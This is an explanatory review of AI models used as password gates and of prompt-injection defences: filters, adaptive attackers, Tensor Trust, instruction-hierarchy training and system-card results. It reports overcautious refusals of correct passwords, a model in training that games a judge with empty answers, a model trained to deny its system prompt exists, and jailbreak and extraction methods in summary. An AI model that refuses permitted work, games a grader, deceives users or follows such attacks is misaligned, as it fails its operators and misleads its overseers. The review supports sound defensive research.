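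Defences can make replies worse even when the model doesn't refuse. With the long instruction, GPT-4's typical reply to an ordinary request was about 15% shorter than without any defence. It also became more likely to write the password, an everyday English word, in an unrelated answer. This happened in 5.0% of its replies to honest requests, compared with 0.7% when it had no instruction to protect the password. The string filters eliminated these accidental appearances.

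A gate can also limit repeated attempts by ending the session after it has blocked a set number of messages, much as NIST's rules limit fingerprint attempts. When Pfister and colleagues set the limit at three, the combined defence stopped 75% of the successful attacks that had got past all the individual checks.

Honest users can hit the same limit. If someone sends ten borderline messages to the GPT-4 chatbot, and each independently has a 26.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least three flags is about 51%. For ten ordinary messages, each with a 1.9% chance, it is less than 0.1%. The developer therefore needs to know what honest users of the application ask about before choosing a limit.

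### The case for layers

Supporters of layered defences accept that attackers can beat any single filter. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper on detecting prompt injection, argues that making one detector 10% better on a fixed benchmark usually does not make it measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It recommends adding detectors that work in unrelated ways. The attacker then has to evade all of them with the same message, which is harder than evading one improved detector.

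The Gandalf data give this some support. Only 14.5% of the resubmitted attacks triggered all three defences, and each defence caught some attacks that the other two missed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* also supports layering defences. Its automated attacker extracted the secrets when each of five defences was used alone. These included an input filter and several kinds of protective instruction. When the researchers combined all five, 5,000 attacks produced 23 leaks, none of which contained a secret. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each disclosed secret counts for 0.30. Layers can therefore make an attack much harder, at least for an attacker with a fixed number of tries.

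### What adaptive attackers do to filters

Nasr and colleagues tested four model-based filters that screen for prompt injection. Their automated attacker received each filter's verdict and confidence score and used them to rewrite its attempts. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

Real attackers rarely see a confidence score, so these rates may be higher than an ordinary application would face. But the human competitors, who had less information, also found hundreds of successful attacks. Many of the successful messages looked like routine business notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real ones. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. But they recommend filters as a limited part of a defence, because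 filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

Filters also differ widely in newer tests. *CounterSteer* (2026) gave an automated attacker six rounds to improve its injections against AI agents. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the attacker succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, 53% with PromptGuard-2 and 17% with PIGuard. With Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73%, 67% and 36%. Most of PromptGuard-2's failures were against the attacker's starting messages, before any rewriting. PIGuard did much better here than in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, but the models and attackers differed, so the results don't show that the filter has improved.

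*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack on each of several defences with the strongest adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks, a group that included PIGuard.

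The most recent models resist attacks better, but the number of tries still matters. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had the full budget. The attacker rarely succeeded in the same paper's 25-query test against Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was protected by the defences that Google runs outside the model. This result is encouraging for layered defences in a commercial product, but 25 queries is a small number for such a test.

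The string filter that checked outputs in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* never leaked, which seems to contradict all this. The input filter in the same study failed after 39 rounds of ten attacks each. The researchers explain that an input filter has to anticipate endless ways of asking, whereas an output filter only has to look for a few known strings.

But their scoring program looked for the same strings as the filter. The filter blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, and the program counted a leak only when such text reached the attacker. The researchers acknowledge that a reply that encoded or paraphrased the secret would have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The result is therefore good evidence that a string filter stops verbatim leaks, but not that the secrets were safe. Players regularly got past string filters in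 Gandalf and the SaTML competition, where they won by working out the secret in whatever form it appeared.

### Why two filters can fail together

Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same attack only 1% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that examine the same message:

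P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0 the formula gives the 1% above. With ρ = 0.5 it gives 5.5%, and with ρ = 1 it gives 10%, so the second filter adds nothing.

Two filters built on similar models may miss the same attacks for several reasons. They may have learned from the same examples of attacks, and they may be weak in the same languages or at recognising the same ways of disguising an attack. In Gandalf, the model filter always ran on the same model as the chatbot. Pfister and colleagues give this as one reason the filter was unexpectedly weak, because a message that misled the chatbot was likely to mislead the filter too. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues beat were also similar to one another. All three were small classifiers that their developers had trained on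 mixtures of harmless messages and known attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much of this shared failure comes from the filters themselves. They put seven defences around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse, rather than attempts to extract secrets. For each pair of defences, they calculated how closely the requests that got past one matched those that got past the other.

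The correlations between defences were high, but two separate runs of the attack against the undefended model also had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of defences was clearly above that level. The most similar pair, two classifiers that both read Vicuna's internal activity, had a correlation of 0.65. Most of the overlap arose because some requests succeeded easily whichever defence was in place. Two filters can therefore fail together because they face the same hard cases, and using two different kinds of model would not remove that cause. Using similar models might still add a small effect, which the study's estimates were too imprecise to detect.

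Testing the layers separately also made the combined defences look more effective than they were. One defence, a model filter with eight billion parameters, provided almost all the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. When the researchers tested the other six defences separately, 47% of requests got past every one of them, but 57% got through when the researchers attacked the six combined. The best of the six let through 65% on its own. None of the four pairs tested let through fewer requests than its stronger member did alone.

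All seven defences together let through 2% of the harmful requests, which was not measurably better than the model filter's 3%. But they refused 83% of 100 harmless requests, compared with 26% for the model filter alone and 8% for the undefended model. The combination refused 23 requests that none of the seven defences had refused separately, because some of the defences changed the model's input and made the model refuse more often. It also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests.

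The strong filter's 3% applied to only one kind of attacker. When another model rewrote the requests, 19% of them got past the filter, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. A developer who wants a second layer that fails for different reasons may do better with a check in ordinary code that limits what the system can do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on this type of defence succeeded 4.2% of the time with fixed wording and 2.6% with an adaptive template, although the researchers tried only one such template.

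## Checking a password that a user types

A model that checks a password has to be exact, because a right entry may differ from a wrong one by a single character.

Some public chatbots already include a password check. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, collected system prompts from OpenAI's store and a similar Hugging Face service. In one prompt, the model plays a duck in Baltimore's harbour and may reveal its backstory only to a user who types an exact phrase.

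### How ordinary code and a model compare two strings

Suppose the right code is HERON-42. An ordinary program compares the user's entry with the code byte by byte, and grants access only if every byte matches and the lengths are the same. HERON-43 fails at the last byte. A written request to be let in also fails, because nothing in the entry can change how the program makes the comparison.

A model gate's system prompt contains the code and an instruction to reply "access granted" if the user enters the code and "access denied" otherwise. The model processes the system prompt and the user's entry as one sequence of tokens. Both replies begin with "access", so the model decides at the second word, where it might give "granted" a probability of 98% and "denied" 2%. The application then opens the account if the reply contains "access granted".

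A language model has no step that only compares the user's entry with the correct password. Models learn in training to detect when one piece of text repeats another, and a match makes the model more likely to answer "granted". But everything else in the entry affects the same probability, including a claim to be the account's owner or a new instruction, so the entry can change how the model checks it.

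The software that divides text into tokens can split the same characters differently depending on the text around them. Two identical codes may therefore reach the model as different tokens, which complicates the comparison.

### How accurately models compare exact strings

Most of the evidence on how well models compare strings exactly is indirect. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on six tasks that ordinary code can do perfectly, but none of the tasks was to check whether two strings are identical. The closest task was to calculate edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. This number is zero only when the strings are identical. Given four worked examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave the right number 89% of the time, and no other model exceeded 43%.

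Checking a password is easier than counting the differences between two strings, because the model only has to detect whether there are any. It could miscount three differences and still be right that the strings differ. Another task was to say whether a string reads the same backwards, which also needs only a yes or a no. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B answered correctly 95.2% of the time when it answered directly and 88.6% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first.

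Some of the errors come from how models split text into tokens. When models had to count the characters in an English word without reasoning first, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. They did better on random strings, whose tokens average 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for English. A random code may therefore be easier for a model to check than a passphrase of ordinary words, although Larni and colleagues did not test passwords. The largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

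An earlier benchmark, *CharBench* (2025), found an average accuracy of 50% on character-level tasks, and GPT-4o scored highest at 71%. Models had more trouble finding the position of a character than counting how often it occurred. Position matters for passwords because AB12 and A1B2 are different passwords that contain the same characters.

Sam and colleagues come closest to testing passwords that are almost right. In a harder version of their benchmark, the user has to supply between two and ten passwords in a fixed order, one per message. In the conversations where the model should withhold the information, only one password is wrong, sometimes by a slight misspelling, so the model can't succeed just by counting messages. Most models became worse at withholding the information as the number of passwords grew, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed accurate. The conversations also became longer, so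 the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from difficulty comparing passwords.

### Correct passwords that the model refuses

Ordinary code never refuses a correctly typed password, but models often do. In the single-password test by Sam and colleagues, the seven commercial models fulfilled between 82.4% (OpenAI's o4-mini) and 95.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of requests that came with the correct password. The prompts even included an example of how to respond to a right and a wrong request, which had made the OpenAI models less likely to refuse. Gemini's failure rate of 4.6% would just meet the 5% limit that NIST recommends for biometrics, but a correct password is always the same, unlike fingerprint readings, which vary slightly each time.

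The published examples suggest that sounding unsure is one cause of wrong refusals. GPT-4o and o4-mini refused users who gave the right password but said, for instance, that they believed it was correct, whereas a byte comparison of the passwords would have accepted them.

The models' behaviour changed even more when the researchers put each request inside a fixed jailbreak, a text meant to get a model past its restrictions. GPT-4o still disclosed nothing in response to wrongful requests, but the share of rightful requests it served fell from 83.4% to 37.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash served 95.8% of the rightful requests, but the share of wrongful ones it handled correctly fell from 100% to 40.4%. The jailbreak did not change whether the password was correct, so both models were responding to the text around it, GPT-4o by refusing more often and Gemini by complying more often.

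Letting models reason before they answer made little difference. With reasoning, Qwen-3 14B served 91.6% of legitimate requests, up from 88.6%, but the smaller Qwen-3 8B became less accurate.

### Two routes to a false accept

An attacker can get past the password check in two ways, and each needs a different defense. They can extract the password from the model and then enter it, or hijack the model so that it approves them without the password.

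When an attacker extracts the code and enters it, the log looks the same as if the rightful owner had entered it. Changing the code shuts the attacker out only until they extract the new one. The weakness comes from the design, because the model needs to have the code to check an entry against it. Conventional login systems store only a hash, a value computed from the password that is impractical to reverse, and limit the number of guesses.

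After a hijacking, the log contains an approval next to an entry that doesn't match the password. A few lines of ordinary code could catch every such case by comparing the entry with the password, but an owner who adds them no longer needs the model's verdict.

### Tensor Trust

Toyer and colleagues collected data on both routes from players of their 2023 bank game, who submitted 563,349 attacks (294,680 distinct) and 118,377 defences (95,706 distinct).

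A defence consisted of an opening text, an access code and a closing text. When a player saved one, the game put the code between the two texts and sent the whole to the model. It accepted the defence only if the model replied "access granted" and nothing else, apart from punctuation. An attacker's entry went into the same place as the code, so the rule for every entry was:

access = G(L(opening text, entry, closing text))

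Here L is the language model and G is a short piece of code that checks whether the model's reply contains "access granted". G is deterministic, but it examines only that reply. No code compares the password the user typed with the correct one.

Attackers could see the model's reply but not the defence. An unsuccessful attack earned the defender a small reward. Players could see the attacks on their own accounts, so successful methods spread quickly. Most players began with direct requests, then moved to a particular role-play, and later to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly.

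The researchers built two benchmarks from the first 127,000 attacks and 46,000 defences, all of which used GPT-3.5 Turbo. They removed near-duplicate defences and those with long codes, because long codes often worked as attacks. They also required the correct code to work on at least two of three reference models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 and Google's PaLM 2). This left 3,839 of 39,371 defences. They paired these at random with attacks that had worked in the game, and kept the pairs in which the attack succeeded against at least two of the reference models. After checking the results by hand, they kept 775 hijacking attacks and 569 extraction attacks.

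The table shows how often each model failed. The last column gives the share of correct codes that the model refused in the hijacking benchmark. The shares for the extraction benchmark are similar.

| Model | Hijacking attacks that won approval | Extraction attacks that revealed the code | Correct codes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (reference) | 81.6% | 87.7% | 10.8% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 (reference) | 54.1% | 57.9% | 22.4% |
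| PaLM 2 (reference) | 89.8% | 87.9% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 30.9% | 18.3% |
| Claude 2 | 46.9% | 49.1% | 47.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.9% | 55.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.6% | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.9% | 81.9% | 54.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 58.9% | 66.7% | 36.3% |

Every attack in the benchmarks had already beaten at least two of the three reference models, so these models look worse against attacks than they would on a random sample of attacks. The same selection makes them look better at accepting correct codes. Comparing the other six models is fairer, but only for attacks that people had developed against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

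GPT-4 was by far the best of the six, but it still refused almost one in five correct codes. Llama 2 7B withstood two thirds of the hijacking attacks mainly because it refused nearly everything. It once rejected a code on the grounds that denying access because of a password might be unethical. Claude 2 tended to treat correct codes as attacks. The Llama 2 chat models also wrote long refusals that revealed parts of the defence, which helps explain why the 70B version leaked the code so often.

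The extraction benchmark counts only replies that contain the code verbatim, ignoring case. To study less direct leaks, the researchers assembled 230 examples, many of which involve hints, riddles or translations. When used to detect leaks, GPT-4 caught 84% of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 13%.

Toyer and colleagues also tried attacks from the game on real products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, as they stood in September 2023. These products had no password to protect, so the researchers tested whether the attacks could get them to do things they normally refused to do. They chose three promising attacks and combined each with ten wordings of a request for a joke about Kim Jong Un. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, but the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Bing Chat and the writing tool Notion AI gave dangerous instructions only after the researchers reworked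 the attacks by hand.

This is evidence that some methods carry over, but it is more about the models' safety training than their use as gates. The researchers also looked for products where an attacker could override the owner's instructions, and found that this was usually so easy that the more elaborate attacks were unnecessary.

### Tests of following simple rules

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes password checks among its 14 scenarios, which are based on computer security and children's games. The Authentication scenario combines three rules. In the AccessControl scenario, several users share a conversation, and each message begins with the sender's name. Some rules forbid an action, such as revealing a secret, and others require one, such as giving a particular reply to the right input. A few lines of code score each response.

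The benchmark has 1,695 test cases. In the easiest set, the model has to follow the rules after an unrelated conversation. The next set adds direct requests to break a rule, and the hardest uses tricks such as hypothetical stories and misleading interpretations of the rules. The scoring code looks for exact text, including capitalization, so a model that must not reveal "Open Sesame" passes if it writes "open sesame". This makes the pass rates for secrets somewhat too high.

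Most of the more than 100 models did badly. The strongest version of GPT-4 still failed 93 cases, 18 of them direct requests. Claude 3 Opus, which came second among the model families, obeyed the prohibitions in 88% of the direct-request cases but did what it was supposed to do in only 73%. Llama 2 7B Chat obeyed the prohibitions in 82% but did what it was supposed to do in only 2%, so a developer who tested only the prohibitions would have thought it a fairly good gate. The paper gives no separate scores for Authentication and AccessControl, so these figures also include the games.

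Across the open models, scores for obeying prohibitions had either no correlation or a negative one with scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Chance also had a large effect. Mu and colleagues ran the base version of Llama 2 7B on every case 32 times at a temperature of 0.9. The model passed 224 cases every time and failed 266 every time, but it passed each of the other 1,205 (71%) in some runs and failed it in others.

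*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* repeated the two harder sets on newer models in early 2025, with the rules in the system prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 93.5% of the cases, GPT-4o passed 91.7%, and DeepSeek R1 passed 56.6%. Averaging the 2023 paper's results in the same way gives 93.2% for the strongest GPT-4, so the best score hardly changed in over a year. The comparison is approximate because the newer test left out a reminder to give the system prompt priority. On attacks from Tensor Trust, GPT-4o and o3-mini both averaged about 85%.

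The newer study also found that a rule becomes less reliable when the prompt contains other rules. The researchers added up to 20 simple if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, with no attacker and no conflicting instructions. Every model's pass rate approached zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts they collected had about five rules on average, so a password rule would rarely be the only one.

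More recent evidence comes from *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop role-playing game in which some actions succeed only if the player passes a dice roll that the referee must call for. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees, with players who described their actions persuasively. On average, the models skipped the required roll 9.3% of the time. The rate was 7.2% for GPT-5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, at 18.2% compared with 14.3%. Skipping a dice roll is only loosely like approving a user without a password, but in both cases the model grants a request without the check that its instructions require.

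### Model judges that accept empty answers

Developers also use models as judges to check answers when they train other models. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs "yes" if the response agrees with the reference. As in a password check, the judge's input includes the right answer.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report coming across a flaw in language-model judges when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openings with no answer in them, which the judge kept marking as correct. The training process rewarded whatever the judge accepted, so the model learned to write these openings without anyone setting out to attack the judge.

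The researchers then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions:

| Judge | Average false accept rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
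| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with empty answers as well | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed this. On 500 ordinary responses, Qwen2.5 72B agreed closely with human judges, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. Asking it to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered its average rate of accepting empty answers to 50.9%, but this raised the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

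These rates probably overstate the risk for passwords, because a password must match exactly, whereas a judge has to accept a right answer in different words. Seeing the question also seems to mislead the judge. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference, Qwen2.5 72B's false accept rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions.

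Retraining nearly eliminated the problem. The new training set combined 160,000 existing examples of judged answers with 20,000 empty answers marked as wrong. Most of the improvement came from the existing examples, which alone cut Qwen2.5 7B's rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the empty answers cut it to 0.1%. The judge's agreement with humans stayed about the same (0.90 compared with 0.91), so it had not simply become stricter. But the empty answers were the same general kind as those in the test, and an adaptive attacker would look for a different kind.

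## Training models to put the owner's instructions first

AI companies also train models to follow the application owner's instructions when a user's message contradicts them. They train the model on conversations that contain such conflicts and reward it for following the owner. Researchers call this *instruction hierarchy* training. Unlike filters, it changes the model itself and is meant to make it a better gate.

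### How the training works

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared existing language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. Their method ranks text by its source, with the system prompt first, the user's instructions second, and text from tools, such as web pages, last.

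The ranking of instructions matters only when they conflict. A chatbot that sells cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should ignore an instruction to sell a car for one dollar. Training therefore needs examples of instructions the model should follow and instructions it should ignore.

To create training examples with compatible instructions, the researchers have a language model write a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. They then put the parts at different priority levels and train the target model to reply as if the whole request had come from the system prompt.

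To create training examples with conflicting instructions, a language model writes a system prompt containing a rule, such as never giving legal advice, and then a user message that tries to get the model being trained to break it. That model should usually reply as if it had never seen the user's instruction. If it can't sensibly do that, it should refuse.

The model should likewise refuse explicit requests for the system prompt or a key inside it, but answer ordinary questions, such as whether it can search the web. In one training example, a user asks what the first message in the chat was, and the target reply is that the user's question was the first. This is untrue, so the model is learning to protect the system prompt by denying that it exists.

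Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in two stages. The model first learned to reproduce the right replies. It then went through reinforcement learning, which scores each reply and makes the model more likely to write the kind that scores well. The trained model was up to 63% better at resisting the kinds of attack in its training than a version that had not seen the hierarchy examples. It also resisted attacks that were deliberately left out of its training, including attempts to extract passwords in Gandalf and Tensor Trust. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without any training, helped much less.

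The trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless messages that resembled jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more training data to fix this. They also thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI has since put a *developer* rank between the system and the user. The system message now belongs to OpenAI, and an application's owner usually writes a developer message, so a test of the system message doesn't necessarily show how well a model will stick to the owner's instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, and its training method takes into account how serious a violation is.

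### IH-Challenge

In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of training tasks for the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three problems that the tasks had to avoid. A model may break a complicated instruction because it is unable to follow it, not because it obeyed the wrong person. If another model does the grading, some of the grades will be wrong. And a model can earn high grades by refusing everything.

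Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the right behaviour by narrowing down a set of acceptable replies, one rank at a time. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i, starting from the top:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none is

If the developer requires a particular data format and the user asks for an answer in French, the model should follow both instructions and write French in that format. But if the user asks for a PIN that the developer has told the model to protect, the instructions conflict, and the model should follow the developer's.

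Each task has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for the attacker's message and a short Python program that grades the reply. The instructions, such as using the word "kiwi", avoiding emoji or keeping a four-digit PIN secret, are easy to follow when nobody interferes. Some tasks combine two to six such instructions. A language model wrote the tasks and the grading programs, and the researchers kept only the programs that correctly distinguished right sample answers from wrong ones.

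They had good reason not to use a model to grade the responses. In one published example, the system message requires a lower-case label and the attacker asks for a capital letter. The model correctly answers in lower case, but the judging model marks the attack as successful.

The attacks are not in the data set. An attacking model writes them during training:

1. The attacking model, which has no safety restrictions, receives the high-ranking instruction and drafts a message meant to get it broken.
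2. Software tries the message on the current version of the model in training, and the marking program reports whether the attack worked.
3. The attacking model revises the message, within a fixed number of tries, and submits a final version.
4. The model in training writes several replies to the final version. The program marks them, and the training makes replies like the successful ones more likely.

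The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it tries them out on an improving opponent.

The researchers applied this to GPT-5 Mini and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R. The table gives the share of cases that each version handled correctly. RealGuardrails is a test that Mu and colleagues published with *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
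|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Gandalf, password in the system message | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, password in the developer message | 98% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, defence in the system message | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, defence in the developer message | 76% | 91% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten conflicts | 82% | 89% |
| Harmless requests based on IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
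| Harmless requests based on Tensor Trust | 91% | 90% |

The Gandalf scores are not very informative because GPT-5 Mini had almost no room to improve. The most relevant row for someone who wants to run a password gate is probably Tensor Trust with the defence in the developer message. The trained model still failed 9% of those cases, and the attacks in them date from a 2023 game.

The last two rows show tests for excessive refusal, in which the higher-ranking instruction permits the user's request, for example by stating that the PIN is not confidential. The training data also contain harmless requests that the attacking model has rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

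When Guo and colleagues left these harmless requests out of training, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the average score on the refusal checks fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The full training also made the model worse in ordinary use. On questions typical of ChatGPT, GPT-5 Mini's answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 71% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini-R's did so 66% of the time. A score for how well users would like the model's style also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40.

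### People attacking the trained model

Guo and colleagues then hired 127 people to attack the models on tasks from IH-Challenge. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked, and each assignment carried a bounty, usually $510, for those who succeeded. Some attackers faced GPT-5 Mini-R with a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each reply against the ranking.

| Defence | Tasks that attackers broke | Average attempts per task | Success rate per attempt |
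|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R with monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The training cut the attackers' success rate by about two thirds, even though they tried harder against the trained model. This is better evidence than the benchmark scores because the attackers could adapt.

The rates appear to describe one person working on one assignment, but most assignments went to 17 people. If each of the 17 independently has an 11.7% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.883^17, or about 88%. The real figure is probably lower because some assignments were harder than others, and most of the 17 would have failed the hard ones. But once one attacker extracts a secret, it is no longer secret from the others, so the chance that anyone succeeds should matter more to an owner than the individual rate.

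On the fixed benchmarks, adding a monitor or a similar safeguard to GPT-5 Mini-R improved robustness only a little and reduced general ability by more, and some safeguards made both worse. The monitor helped more against people who adapted their attacks, cutting their success rate by more than a third.

### Password tests in OpenAI's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model. Several of OpenAI's cards include two tests that closely resemble a model gate's job. In *password protection*, the system message contains a password that the model must not reveal. In *phrase protection*, the system message contains an instruction not to write a certain phrase, such as "access granted". The attack comes in either a user message or a developer message, and the score is the share of attacks that the model resists.

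OpenAI (2024) introduced both tests in the *o1 System Card*, which compares GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons before it answers. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, February 2025) reports results for the user-message versions. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, April 2025) gives all four scores for those two newer reasoning models and for a later version of o1.

| Model and date of card | Phrase, attack by user | Phrase, attack by developer | Password, attack by user | Password, attack by developer |
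|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (December 2024) | 74% | 82% | 85% | 69% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 91% | 70% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 86% | not given | 92% | not given |
| o1, later version (April 2025) | 98% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 97% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 94% | 85% | 100% | 98% |

Models improved much faster at protecting passwords than at withholding phrases. When the attack came from a developer, o1 was worse than GPT-4o at withholding a phrase, the only hierarchy test in that card where it scored lower. Failing to withhold a phrase is more worrying in a gate than revealing a password, because it lets an attacker hijack the gate.

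The two rows for o1 show that scores can change while a model keeps its name. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from the latest version of each live model. By April, an owner who had relied on the December figures would have been running a somewhat different gate, in this case a better one.

Both tests consist entirely of attacks, so neither measures false rejects.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published its half of the results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% on protecting a password from attacks by the user. The Claude models matched or slightly outperformed o3 and o4-mini on phrase protection.

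In one published failure, the system prompt told Opus 4 to grant access only to someone who entered the password and to give everyone else an empty reply. When a user asked it to repeat its instructions, Opus 4 reasoned that this was a trick and that it should not reveal the password, but then revealed it. This presumably happened in the phrase test, since Opus 4 made no mistakes in the password test. Evidently, a model that correctly states what it should do can't be relied on to do it.

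In two other examples, the model resisted the attack but didn't give the reply that the system prompt prescribed. o3 used a standard refusal, and Sonnet 4 explained that it was Claude and would not engage with manipulation. Neither reply let anyone in. But software that expects one of two exact phrases would have received neither, so the developer has to decide in advance how it handles any other reply. The safe choice is to treat it as a refusal.

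The joint evaluation was also an easy test by then. The system prompt in its published password example is identical to the one that Wallace and colleagues had used the year before with attacks from Gandalf. Another test replayed conversations in which people had attacked particular OpenAI models. OpenAI warns that this doesn't compare models like for like, because other models may have weaknesses that the replayed conversations don't expose.

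By September 2026 OpenAI had switched to automated attackers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one score for users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, instead of separate scores for phrases and passwords. Astra resisted 99.99% of these direct attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, so Astra's failure rate is about a fifth of Sol's. The system card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol.

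The attacks came from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist attacks, so Astra's scores measure how well it resists a kind of attacker it was trained against. In an outside test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 indirect attacks from its own competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

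### Locks trained into a model's weights

All of these tests concern secrets and rules in the prompt. A developer can also train access restrictions into the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. In *SudoLM* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models to answer questions about a protected subject fully when the user's prompt includes a key, and to refuse when it doesn't. A medical publisher, for instance, could give doctors a key to information it withholds from the public.

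Liu and colleagues tested the method in two applications. They reported that the key controlled access to the protected knowledge and that the model remained useful for other tasks.

When someone without the key asks a question, neither the key nor the protected information is in the text that the model processes, as a secret in the system prompt would be. Requests to translate or repeat the prompt therefore cannot expose either. But the model still has the knowledge, and only a learned tendency to refuse keeps it from answering. An attacker can try to overcome that tendency with the same kinds of jailbreak that work on other refusals.

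Keys trained into a model's weights are also harder to manage than passwords in a system prompt. An owner can change a password in seconds, but has to retrain the model to change a key. If many people share one key, the model can't tell them apart or shut out only one. The method also suits knowledge that rarely changes, such as medical facts, much better than bank balances.

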